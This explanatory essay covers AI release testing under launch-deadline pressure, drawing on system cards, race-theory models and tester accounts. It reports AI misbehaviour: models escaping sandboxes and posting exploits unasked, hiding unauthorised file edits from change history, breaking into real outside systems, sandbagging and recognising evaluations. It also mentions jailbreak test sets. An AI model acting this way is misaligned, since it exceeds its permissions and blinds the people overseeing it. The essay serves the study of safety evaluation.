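# Release deadlines and unexplained results in AI safety testing

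## What release tests show and what an anomaly asks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before a company sells such a model or opens it to users, it runs release tests to help decide whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Much of what testers see is what they were looking for, but occasionally they find an anomaly, which is a result or behaviour that they did not expect and cannot yet explain. Finding the cause can take longer than the launch date allows, and good results on the planned tests do not explain the anomaly.

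### From training to launch

Developers train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, developers turn it into an assistant, largely by rewarding good answers and completed tasks. During training they save copies of the model at different points, called checkpoints, and test several of them. They may also keep a "helpful-only" version that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could have done.

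Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the report on the model's tests and their results published with it, describes the later steps in some detail. Early signs in training suggested the model would be very capable, so Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, before letting staff use it widely. The company had not done this with any earlier model. Internal use began on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's teams tested the model, outside groups got access to it, and subject experts wrote up their findings for colleagues to comment on. The write-ups then went to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on how a model changes the company's assessment of risk. By 7 April, when the card came out, Anthropic had decided against general release and was offering the model only to a small number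 of partners for defensive security work.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar order for the company's September 2026 model. The model had to pass an alignment test before internal use, and then had a period of restricted use, followed by wider use by staff and then launch.

Testers may examine a different checkpoint from the one users get. For Mythos Preview, some of the slowest work was expert red-teaming, in which specialists probe the model for dangerous help, and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Anthropic ran both on an earlier helpful-only checkpoint and used automated scores to argue that it was about as capable as the final model. That inference is reasonable for capability but weaker for odd conduct, which can appear or vanish between checkpoints. All the severe incidents that Anthropic saw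 with Mythos Preview involved versions that predated some of its most effective training fixes.

Developers do most of the testing themselves. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, most evaluations were run in-house, and outside evaluators contributed to the risk findings and the launch decision. For the next version, the outside evaluators included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do. Outside evaluators do not always get access. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the institute had no part in the pre-release evaluations of Mythos 5.1, a first for an Anthropic model.

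By the end of testing, the company needs release evidence, meaning results that let it say the model meets the company's own conditions for launch or a regulator's. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice for the most advanced models on the EU market, gives one list of requirements. Companies that sign it commit to preparing a Model Report for the EU's AI Office before launch. The report must contain a detailed justification for why the risks are acceptable, all the evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

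Companies can release a model without reassuring test results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

### The main kinds of release test

Tests of dangerous capability measure how much harm a model could do if it tried, or if someone used it to cause harm. Anthropic built one such test from Firefox 147, a version of the web browser with security flaws that its makers have since fixed. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 50 categories of crash and asked it to turn one into an exploit that could read a secret file and copy it elsewhere. It ran five trials per category, 250 in all, and scored each 0 for no progress, 0.5 for partial control or 1 for full code execution. Mythos Preview reliably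 produced working exploits, while an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, had earlier done so twice in several hundred attempts.

Testers usually switch off some safeguards for this kind of work because they want to know what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran its own exploit-writing test that way, and during such testing in July 2026 its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

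A high score does not by itself stop a launch. OpenAI's published safety framework sets out which test results call for which safeguards or a halt. Astra was the company's first model to reach the framework's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and OpenAI released it with stronger protections. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

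A good deal therefore depends on the tests of misuse safeguards, which measure whether those protections hold under attack. OpenAI compiled a fixed set of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model past its refusals, covering biology, violence and cybersecurity. Other AI models had written the prompts to defeat earlier GPT models. Half came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of training, to check that Astra had not just adapted to one style of attack. The score is the share of attacks that the model itself refuses, without the separate filters that OpenAI runs in its products.

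Tests of conduct examine what a model does as an agent, using tools over many steps without a person approving each one. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computer for testing). A model could solve most of these scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

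None of those escapes, however unwelcome, is an anomaly in the sense used here, because the testers built the scenarios to provoke escapes and planned to count them. Much the same behaviour can need explaining in another test, as when an outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment. Anthropic handled that as an incident and rated it low in severity.

### An invented example: the deleted log

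In this invented case, a company has built a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software on its own. The company plans to launch the agent after 20 working days of testing, at 2,000 runs a day. After 10,000 runs, testers have found one in which the agent deleted a file that nobody had asked it to touch. The file was a log, in which a program records what has happened.

If the agent finished its coding task, the scoring script may well have marked that run as a success. The testers have a deleted log and several possible explanations for it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts possible causes into system factors (how developers trained and built the agent), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information it had) and cognitive errors (a slip in observing, understanding, deciding or acting). Training may have rewarded tidy folders,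 the instructions may have included a vague line about cleaning up, or the agent may have mistaken the log for a temporary file.

The deletion may also have hidden something. Anthropic reported an earlier case in which an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files it had no permission to edit, then took further steps to keep the edits out of the change history. The innocent explanations and the worrying one can leave the same trace on the disk.

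### Why a pass leaves the anomaly open

Release testers start with a fixed question, such as whether the model refuses certain prompts or can build an exploit from a given set of crashes. They also choose the number of trials, the scoring and the threshold in advance, so they know roughly when they will finish and that the result will be a pass or a fail.

Release test results are not always this clear. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safeguards could plan and run simulated influence campaigns, and it scored in the range that the company associates with one of its harm thresholds. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test looked too easy for current models and used simulated targets instead of people. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that, with production safeguards off, the model refused malicious requests less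 often than any other model compared. The company released it with safeguards on. So a "pass" is often a judgement that the results taken together are good enough, though someone can still make that judgement on a given day.

An anomaly raises a question nobody planned for, so nobody has set how many trials would count as answering it. A harmless case from the Firefox work shows the difference. Almost every successful run had relied on the same two bugs, so Anthropic repeated the test without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model included for comparison, did better in the repeat. After reading a few transcripts, the testers guessed that Sonnet had been spotting those two bugs, failing to exploit them and neglecting the rest. They left this as a hypothesis, which seems fair enough, since the release decision was about Mythos Preview and didn't depend on Sonnet. The test had fully served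 its purpose even though the odd result was still unexplained.

Suppose the hypothetical coding agent passes every test in the plan. Its scores measure how often it did the things the testers chose to count, and deleting logs was not one of them. Passing the same tests again would not help establish whether it deleted the logs to tidy the folder or to conceal something, because both explanations are compatible with a high score.

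High scores and alarming behaviour can also both be real. Anthropic found Mythos Preview its best-aligned model to date on essentially every dimension it could measure, but judged in the same document that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company had released. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sandbox and message the researcher. It did both, then posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites without being asked. Anthropic's explanation is that a more capable model does more damage on the rare occasions when it goes wrong, and that people give it more freedom because it usually behaves well.

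A reasonable objection is that customers care about the rate of bad outcomes, so if testers run enough realistic tasks, a behaviour that is rare enough can stay unexplained. People accept many products on those terms. The argument holds to the extent that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI simulated Astra's behaviour on more than 54,000 of its own internal coding tasks and got roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with the previous model, which is useful to know. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and may behave differently when they do.

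Even an accurate average failure rate can mislead if the failures cluster under particular conditions. If the coding agent deletes logs only when a disk is nearly full, the behaviour will be rare in testing but routine for a customer whose disks are always nearly full. The testers need to know the cause to tell which customers are exposed.

It is hard to predict how long investigating an anomaly will take. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic later described how, in August, staff collecting transcripts to share with METR came across a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. The company had ended the first search when it did because it wanted to disclose quickly.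 Causes can also be hard to find. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, the company's best account was that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined badly. Ezell and colleagues cite this as a cause that was not obvious even to the developer.

### Where a duty to investigate comes from

A company may owe an explanation because it promised one. Safety frameworks and system cards are public, and a company that breaks its commitments invites criticism from staff, customers and the press. But the company can also change those commitments. Anthropic describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary and replaced the second version with a third in February 2026, changing how it judges models against risk thresholds.

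Law is harder to revise, though it covers fewer cases than one might expect. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks, among other binding duties. The code of practice is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company following it complies with the Act, which CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. Under the European Commission's chapter of the code, signatories must investigate serious incidents and supply a root cause analysis, an account of the causes without which the event would not have happened. The listed harms include deaths, serious cybersecurity breaches and serious damage to property, and deleting a log inside a test environment falls far short of these.

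The chapter addresses smaller anomalies only indirectly. Signatories commit to open-ended testing, partly to find unexpected behaviours, and they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty in their assessments. An unexplained deletion creates such uncertainty, so a regulator could reasonably ask how the company had allowed for it. But these commitments don't require the company to find the cause.

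Professional norms are more demanding but less strictly enforced. A tester who dismisses an anomaly may lose the respect of colleagues, but probably won't lose a licence. Aviation, healthcare and heavy industry collect reports of near misses as well as accidents, and aviation investigators trace a mistake back through working conditions and supervision to the organisation itself. Ezell and colleagues want AI developers to adopt these practices, and in 2025 they judged that some of the emerging processes for reporting AI incidents remained underdeveloped.

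The people who would bear the harm also have a claim on the testers. Here, one of them might be an engineer who needs the missing log to work out why a hospital's booking system failed. Their claim does not depend on what any framework or statute includes, but they are the least able to press it, because before launch they do not know that the anomaly exists. The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose definitions Ezell and colleagues use, counts as an AI hazard any event that could plausibly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, rights violations or damage to property. Whether the deleted log qualifies depends partly on why the agent deleted it, so the testers have to look into the cause before they can say how much more investigation they owe. No regulator is waiting for their answer at that point, and the firmest obligation they can show a manager who wants to launch on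 time may be whatever the company wrote down before testing began.

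## Where the deadline comes from and what it does to testing

Company leaders, rather than the test team, usually choose the launch date, considering rivals, events they have announced, investors and the cost of computing. Testers get the days between the end of training and that date, so if training overruns and the launch date stays the same, they have less time to test.

### Rivals, events, investors and computing costs

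People who have worked at the companies often blame rivals' launches for the deadlines. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A competitor that spent three weeks investigating an odd test result that autumn could expect Google to release at least one new model in the meantime. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training methods at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026).

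This kind of pressure mostly takes days off the end of the test period. In the invented case of the coding agent, the testers found the deleted log on the fifth of 20 planned days, after 10,000 runs. If the agent deletes a log once in 10,000 runs on average, the full 40,000 runs would have a 98% chance of including at least one deletion. If a rival's launch cut testing to five days, the chance would fall to 63%. A team that found a deletion on the last afternoon would also have no time to find out why it happened.

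A company can quietly postpone an unannounced launch, but a postponement raises questions once the invitations are out. The date then stays fixed even if the end of training shifts, and testers may have to choose between a few days with the finished model and a longer period with an earlier checkpoint. Testing the checkpoint allows more runs but makes anomalies harder to resolve. If the checkpoint deletes a log and the developers then train it further, the testers need to know whether the finished version still deletes logs. With one day left, they could do 2,000 runs, and even if the extra training had changed nothing, they would have an 82% chance of seeing no deletions.

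The evidence about investors is weaker. OpenAI was a $300bn company by April 2025, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, and The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) refers to a coming share listing by Anthropic. Investors who pay such high prices expect sales to grow, and a new model is the obvious way to grow them. A planned listing could set a deadline much as an announced event does, if the company has promised a product for a particular quarter. But the testers who complained to journalists about short test periods blamed rivals and customer demand, so the link to investors is an inference. A listing might even lengthen testing, since a company about to sell shares has good reason to avoid an embarrassing failure.

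Computing costs reduce the number of test runs more than the number of days of testing. Chips that are running tests can't serve customers or train the next model. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) includes this trade-off in an economic model of the industry. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An agent that runs out of compute halfway through a break-in can score the same as one that could never have managed it.

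Company leaders don't always give safety work the computing power they promised. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to research on controlling the most dangerous kind of AI but never delivered it, according to sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). That was long-term research, not release testing, but both compete with paying customers for the same machines.

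### What testers have described since 2024

The best-documented case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. The Washington Post's July 2024 account cites three anonymous people familiar with the matter and a representative of OpenAI's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI's leaders had set the launch date, and the company invited employees to a party for the model before testing began. The launch was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new safety framework. The testers fitted the evaluations into a single week, despite complaints from employees.

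In the weeks before the short testing period, OpenAI's team did dry runs and lined up human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It warned the Safety Advisory Group, a board that receives the risk scores and advises the company's leaders, that it would have limited time to analyse them. In April, the team and the leaders also agreed that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier, already-tested version of GPT-4o instead. This fallback is a sensible way to meet a deadline without releasing something dangerous, but it suits an alarming result better than a puzzling one, because somebody has to decide within the week whether a deleted log counts as alarming.

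The two sides disagree less about the facts than about whether the testing was adequate. One of the anonymous sources said, "We basically failed at the process." The OpenAI representative confirmed that testing was done in a single week and called the timing "squeezed", but said it was enough to complete the tests. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and had committed to allowing more time in future. Employees had expected the model to pass, so the representative may well be right that a week was enough for the planned tests. But a week that is just long enough for those tests leaves little time to investigate an unexpected result.

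Less than a year later, testers described even shorter periods. On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the matter, reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups just days to evaluate its latest models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while the new o3 model was getting days, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. A person familiar with GPT-4's testing said that dangerous capabilities came to light two months in, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. A test of a few days would end long before that point.

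The same report described tests that OpenAI had skipped or run on other versions of its models. Testers can fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised data, to find out how far someone could misuse it, for instance to make a biological weapon. This requires custom datasets and outside experts, and the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done it only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee called it bad practice to test checkpoints, which are earlier versions of a model, instead of the final model. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to what it released. That is more reassuring about the released model's capabilities than about odd behaviour.

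By July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* was reporting much the same from testers, who in some cases had days where they had once had weeks. Testers also said that they often share a single access point and that the developer caps how many requests it will accept, so they hit the cap before they can finish a large evaluation. If an outside team had four days with the invented coding agent and a cap of 500 runs a day, it would have an 18% chance of seeing the log deletion at least once. Axios did not give the number of days for each model, so its account doesn't show how much testing periods had shrunk since 2025. It does suggest that the problem persisted and also affected outside testers, who depend on the companies for access.

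Better tests can also cost more than testers can pay. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a customer had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that used serious, unpublished flaws. He said that to build it responsibly, the company would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

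Short testing periods also wear people out. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several employees of the UK AI Security Institute had gone on sick leave with stress, according to Kommersant's *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления*. The Financial Times linked the low morale and burnout to a tight schedule for testing unreleased models and to staff's worries about how fast the technology was advancing. The institute had roughly 100 employees in spring 2026 and published its findings on Claude Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. By its own count, the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. If one of the few people who know how a model normally behaves goes on leave, the institute may still finish its planned tests but lose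 the person most likely to notice that a result is strange.

### What automated tests speed up

OpenAI's main reply in 2025 was that it had automated some of its tests and so needed less time. Johannes Heidecke, who then led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Many release tests are fixed sets of prompts or tasks with automatic scoring, so using more machines finishes them sooner. OpenAI's later simulation of GPT-6 Astra on its own coding tasks, for example, was far too large for people to carry out by hand in any realistic test period. Comparing GPT-4's six months of testing with o3's few days overstates how much testing was lost, because a day of testing in 2025 probably covered more than a day in 2023.

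Some tests, such as uplift trials, need human participants however fast the computers are. People also have to decide what a scoring script should check for, since a script that doesn't check for deleted logs will miss them no matter how many runs it scores. Kommersant similarly reports that the institute's work needs people to catch signs of dangerous behaviour that automatic checks may miss.

Automation also produces more anomalies to explain. At 100,000 runs a day, an agent that deletes a log once in 10,000 runs would do so about ten times a day. Ten cases are more useful than one because they might reveal a pattern, such as a nearly full disk each time. But someone still has to read the records, think of possible causes and build a version of the task that distinguishes between them. AI models can do some of this work and are getting better at it, but the models under test have become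 harder to interpret. Lawrence Chan, formerly a researcher at METR, told Axios that they cheat more and are learning to recognise when someone is evaluating them.

The two months that testers needed with GPT-4 can support either side of the argument about automation. Automation would shorten the delay if slow manual work caused it, but would help much less if the testers needed that time to learn what to look for. A company that relies on the automation argument could find out which explanation fits its own tests by recording how long each past anomaly took to explain and how much of that time was spent running the model.

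### Why a careful company might still cut testing

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) explains why a team might take less care even when it understands the danger. In its model, n teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest c − s wins, so any increase in safety lowers a team's score by the same amount. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

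A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point. A win is worth 1 and a loss is worth 0, so this raises the team's expected value by about 0.01. But the team now runs a 1% risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected value by 0.005. The team therefore gains overall by cutting safety, and its rival has the same incentive.

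Both teams keep cutting safety as long as doing so raises their expected payoff. As safety falls, a win is worth less because it is more likely to end in disaster, and the teams stop cutting at s = 0.5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own choice. The general formula is s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Each team still has a 50% chance of winning, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 50% and each team's expected payoff has halved. With five teams, the chance of disaster would be 80%.

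These results depend heavily on the assumptions. When μ is large, skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains a team little. Once μ reaches en, every team chooses complete safety. Less enmity has a similar effect, and if e is 0.5, the two teams in the example take no risks. More information usually makes disaster more likely. If both teams in the original example know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because the leader skimps on safety whenever the other team is close behind.

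Ord's unpublished paper *AI races* argues that companies are unlikely to end up at very low levels of safety because they all have better options, such as drawing lots to decide who drops out. In the two-team example, if the teams tossed a coin and the winner built its AI with complete safety, each would expect 0.5 instead of 0.25, and nobody would face a disaster. But it would be difficult to get the loser to stay out.

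The model fits release testing only loosely. It has a single prize, and each team chooses its level of safety once. A company that launches a month after Google loses some sales but gets another chance with its next release. Customers and regulators can also punish carelessness that causes far less harm than a disaster. Still, the central step of the argument applies wherever an extra day of testing makes a company less likely to be first and being first is worth a great deal.

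Companies also watch one another and respond, which the 2013 model leaves out. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment while safety research advances at a fixed rate. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. They race if that risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and they hold back without government enforcement. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last. Openness helps in this model, whereas it mostly hurt in the 2013 model, because a firm that can see its rival speeding up can respond quickly, which reduces the rival's gain from doing so. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their internal models can do.

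An ordinary anomaly is at the low-risk end of that model. A deleted log may cause a customer serious trouble, but it won't wipe out the profits of the company and all its rivals. So fear of a shared disaster gives a manager little reason to wait for an explanation, unless the anomaly looks like a sign of something much worse.

Gan finds that one company slowing down alone would not achieve much. In Gan's scenario, which is illustrative and not a forecast, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on how much computing they use for research would extend this to 69 months, but if only one lab adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly. Gan also points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026,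 commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. Audits could still improve testing even if launch dates stayed as close together.

Experiments with people offer some evidence, though the setting is very different from a company's launch meeting. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who chose between safe and unsafe development each round. A safe choice moved a player one step forward. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but increased the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The player who took the risk also bore it, as in the earlier race model in *To regulate or not* (2019).

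The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions: that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that their general appetite for risk would affect their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. Participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had just done so, and falling behind also tended to make them more likely to choose it. This analysis was not planned, so it needs repeating, but it fits Coxon's description of people who know the risks and carry on because others are racing.

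### Robinson's argument about culture

David Robinson thinks the problem goes deeper than rules. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he helped draft its safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. In "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026, he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes it needs (reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). He attributed this to the confidence of people who have succeeded by being confident. Their approach to safety, he wrote, begins with "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise" (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*).

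Robinson's main target is iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards as problems appear. There is a good case for the practice, since real users do things that no tester would think of. He accepts that it worked well for chatbots, but in an interview in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he argued that it no longer works now that agents take actions in the world. A company can correct a chatbot's bad answer in the next version, but updating a coding agent won't restore a customer's log that the agent has already deleted.

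Robinson wants AI companies to run more like airports or nuclear power stations, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks will catch the mistake. In release testing, this might mean a second person looks at every anomaly the first tester dismissed. The second check would find nothing most of the time, so it would be easy to drop when a launch is close.

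Culture and competition are hard to separate from outside. Pressure from rivals may explain why OpenAI wanted GPT-4o out in May 2024, but it doesn't explain why the company sent out party invitations before the tests had begun. Yet Coxon thought that Anthropic's staff understood the stakes far better than OpenAI's, and still said that neither company was acting responsibly. Probably a company stands to lose more from a delay when competition is strong, and its culture affects whether anyone with the power to move the date will listen to a tester who asks for more time. Robinson's view deserves weight because he saw a dozen launches from the inside, but he is one witness. His diagnosis is also hard to check, because an auditor can find out whether a company kept to its 20 days of testing much more easily than whether its leaders were humble.

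OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that the company had paused training around the time of the essay, so its leaders will accept some delays. But a pause over an obvious danger is easier to defend to a board than an extra week spent on one missing file.

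## Setting the evidence and the test period before the launch date

A test team can most easily ask for a demanding standard before it has results and before anyone has announced a launch. So the first safeguard against deadline pressure is a short written plan that the team and whoever controls the launch date agree on before testing begins. It sets out which results would permit a launch, which would block one, which checkpoint the results must come from and how long testing will last. Medical researchers register a trial's main outcome before they see its data for much the same reason, since someone who picks the outcome afterwards can often find one that looks good.

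### A plan for the coding agent

The company behind the invented coding agent might write the following rules. The agent may not launch until tests show, with 95% confidence, that the rate of unrequested file deletions is no higher than 1 in 10,000 runs. Only runs with the final checkpoint count. Testing lasts 20 working days, and any anomaly that the team judges serious is investigated for ten working days from the day someone finds it.

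Testers found the deleted log on day five, so under this plan they would have until day 15 to investigate it, and the investigation by itself would not delay the launch. If they had found it on day 19, the launch would move to day 29. Without the ten-day rule, they would have only one day to investigate an anomaly found on day 19.

Now suppose the company writes nothing down. Training overruns, the testers get four days, and they see no deletions. When a manager asks whether that is good enough, nobody has set a limit, so the testers work out what limit four days of clean runs can support, and the company adopts it as its standard. The launch date has in effect determined the standard, although nobody lied or overruled the testers. The deadline can also affect which checkpoint's runs are counted. If the testers have 38,000 clean runs with an early checkpoint and 2,000 with the final one,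 they may be tempted to add them up and report 40,000.

### What a clean record is worth

Simple arithmetic converts the limit of 1 in 10,000 into a number of days. If the agent deletes a file with probability p on each run, the chance of n runs without a deletion is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%, so if the true rate were any higher, testers would see a clean record less than one time in 20. For large n, this limit is about 3/n, because e^−3 is close to 0.05.

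Twenty days of testing give 40,000 runs, and if none of them includes a deletion, the results support an upper limit of about 1 deletion in 13,300 runs. Four days give 8,000 runs and a limit of about 1 in 2,700. If customers later run a million tasks a day, a clean result would still allow for up to 75 deletions a day after the longer test and up to 375 after the shorter one. The plan requires at least 30,000 clean runs, which take 15 days, so only the 20-day test meets it.

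With one deleted log in n runs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n. Even if the remaining 30,000 runs have no deletions, the full 40,000 support a limit of only 1 in 8,400, so the company would have to delay the launch under its plan. Another 7,400 or so clean runs, taking nearly four more days, would bring the limit back to 1 in 10,000. The company should decide before testing whether it would allow that extension, because on day 20, with a launch booked, somebody will probably argue that 1 in 8,400 is close enough.

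These figures hold only if the test runs resemble real use. Testers would learn little about customers whose disks are nearly full from clean runs on machines with empty disks. The runs must also be independent. If the testers gave the agent the same 400 tasks 100 times each, and the task determines whether it deletes anything, they have tested only 400 cases, and the limit could be as weak as 1 in 130. Finally, the runs must use the model that goes on sale. Two thousand clean runs with the final checkpoint support a limit of about 1 in 670, unless the company can show that results from the earlier checkpoint carry over.

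### What the companies' frameworks settle in advance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework, and the plan for testing a model has to fit within it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. In August 2026 the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, but in September OpenAI was still judging GPT-6 Astra by the 2025 thresholds. OpenAI also has a *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and EU rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026.

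Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. Google DeepMind's online summary lists ways to detect dangerous capabilities, plans to reduce the risks, and outside help "where required or appropriate". An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update's tighter security but finds its new governance section thin.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
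|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a test | Each release that the framework covers, plus tests during development | A risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis for a significantly more capable model | Checks for set capability levels throughout a model's life |
| What blocks release | A "High" capability without sufficient safeguards; a "Critical" one can also halt development | No fixed result; the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer weigh risks against benefits | A set capability level calls for measures against severe risks; Google relies on its own judgement |
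| Time reserved for follow-up | None stated | None stated | None in the website summary |
| Who may change the rule | Company leaders, on advice from the Safety Advisory Group and with board oversight | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Google, with limited outside accountability |

OpenAI fixes the most in advance. Before a release, it runs automated evaluations and compares the scores with levels it has already set. A score above the level means the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI then makes the final decision through what it calls a "holistic judgment", which also considers expert testing and how sound the evaluations were. This is defensible, because a test score only approximates what someone could do with the model in the world. But OpenAI makes this judgement late, when the people involved know the launch date is close.

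Two of OpenAI's rules limit how far that judgement can shift. The company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. If a model may be sandbagging, which means doing worse in tests than it would in real use, testers must either find a method that overcomes the problem or assume a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do. Both rules in effect require the company to act on the worse explanation until it has evidence for the better one. If the company applied them to the coding agent, it would choose its safeguards as if the agent had deleted the log to hide something.

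OpenAI has added more conditions since the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before it reaches customers. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI accepts that these steps slow releases, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

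The "Critical" level shows how hard it is to settle everything early. In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out which safeguards would make a Critical model acceptable, so it promised to halt further development of any such model until it had. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach that level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that it did and described the safeguards for release. OpenAI did make real sacrifices. It paused its largest planned reinforcement-learning run, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI may also have begun work on the standard long before August. Still, it published the conditions for releasing a Critical model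 when it already had one that it wanted to release, and outsiders can't tell how much that affected the conditions.

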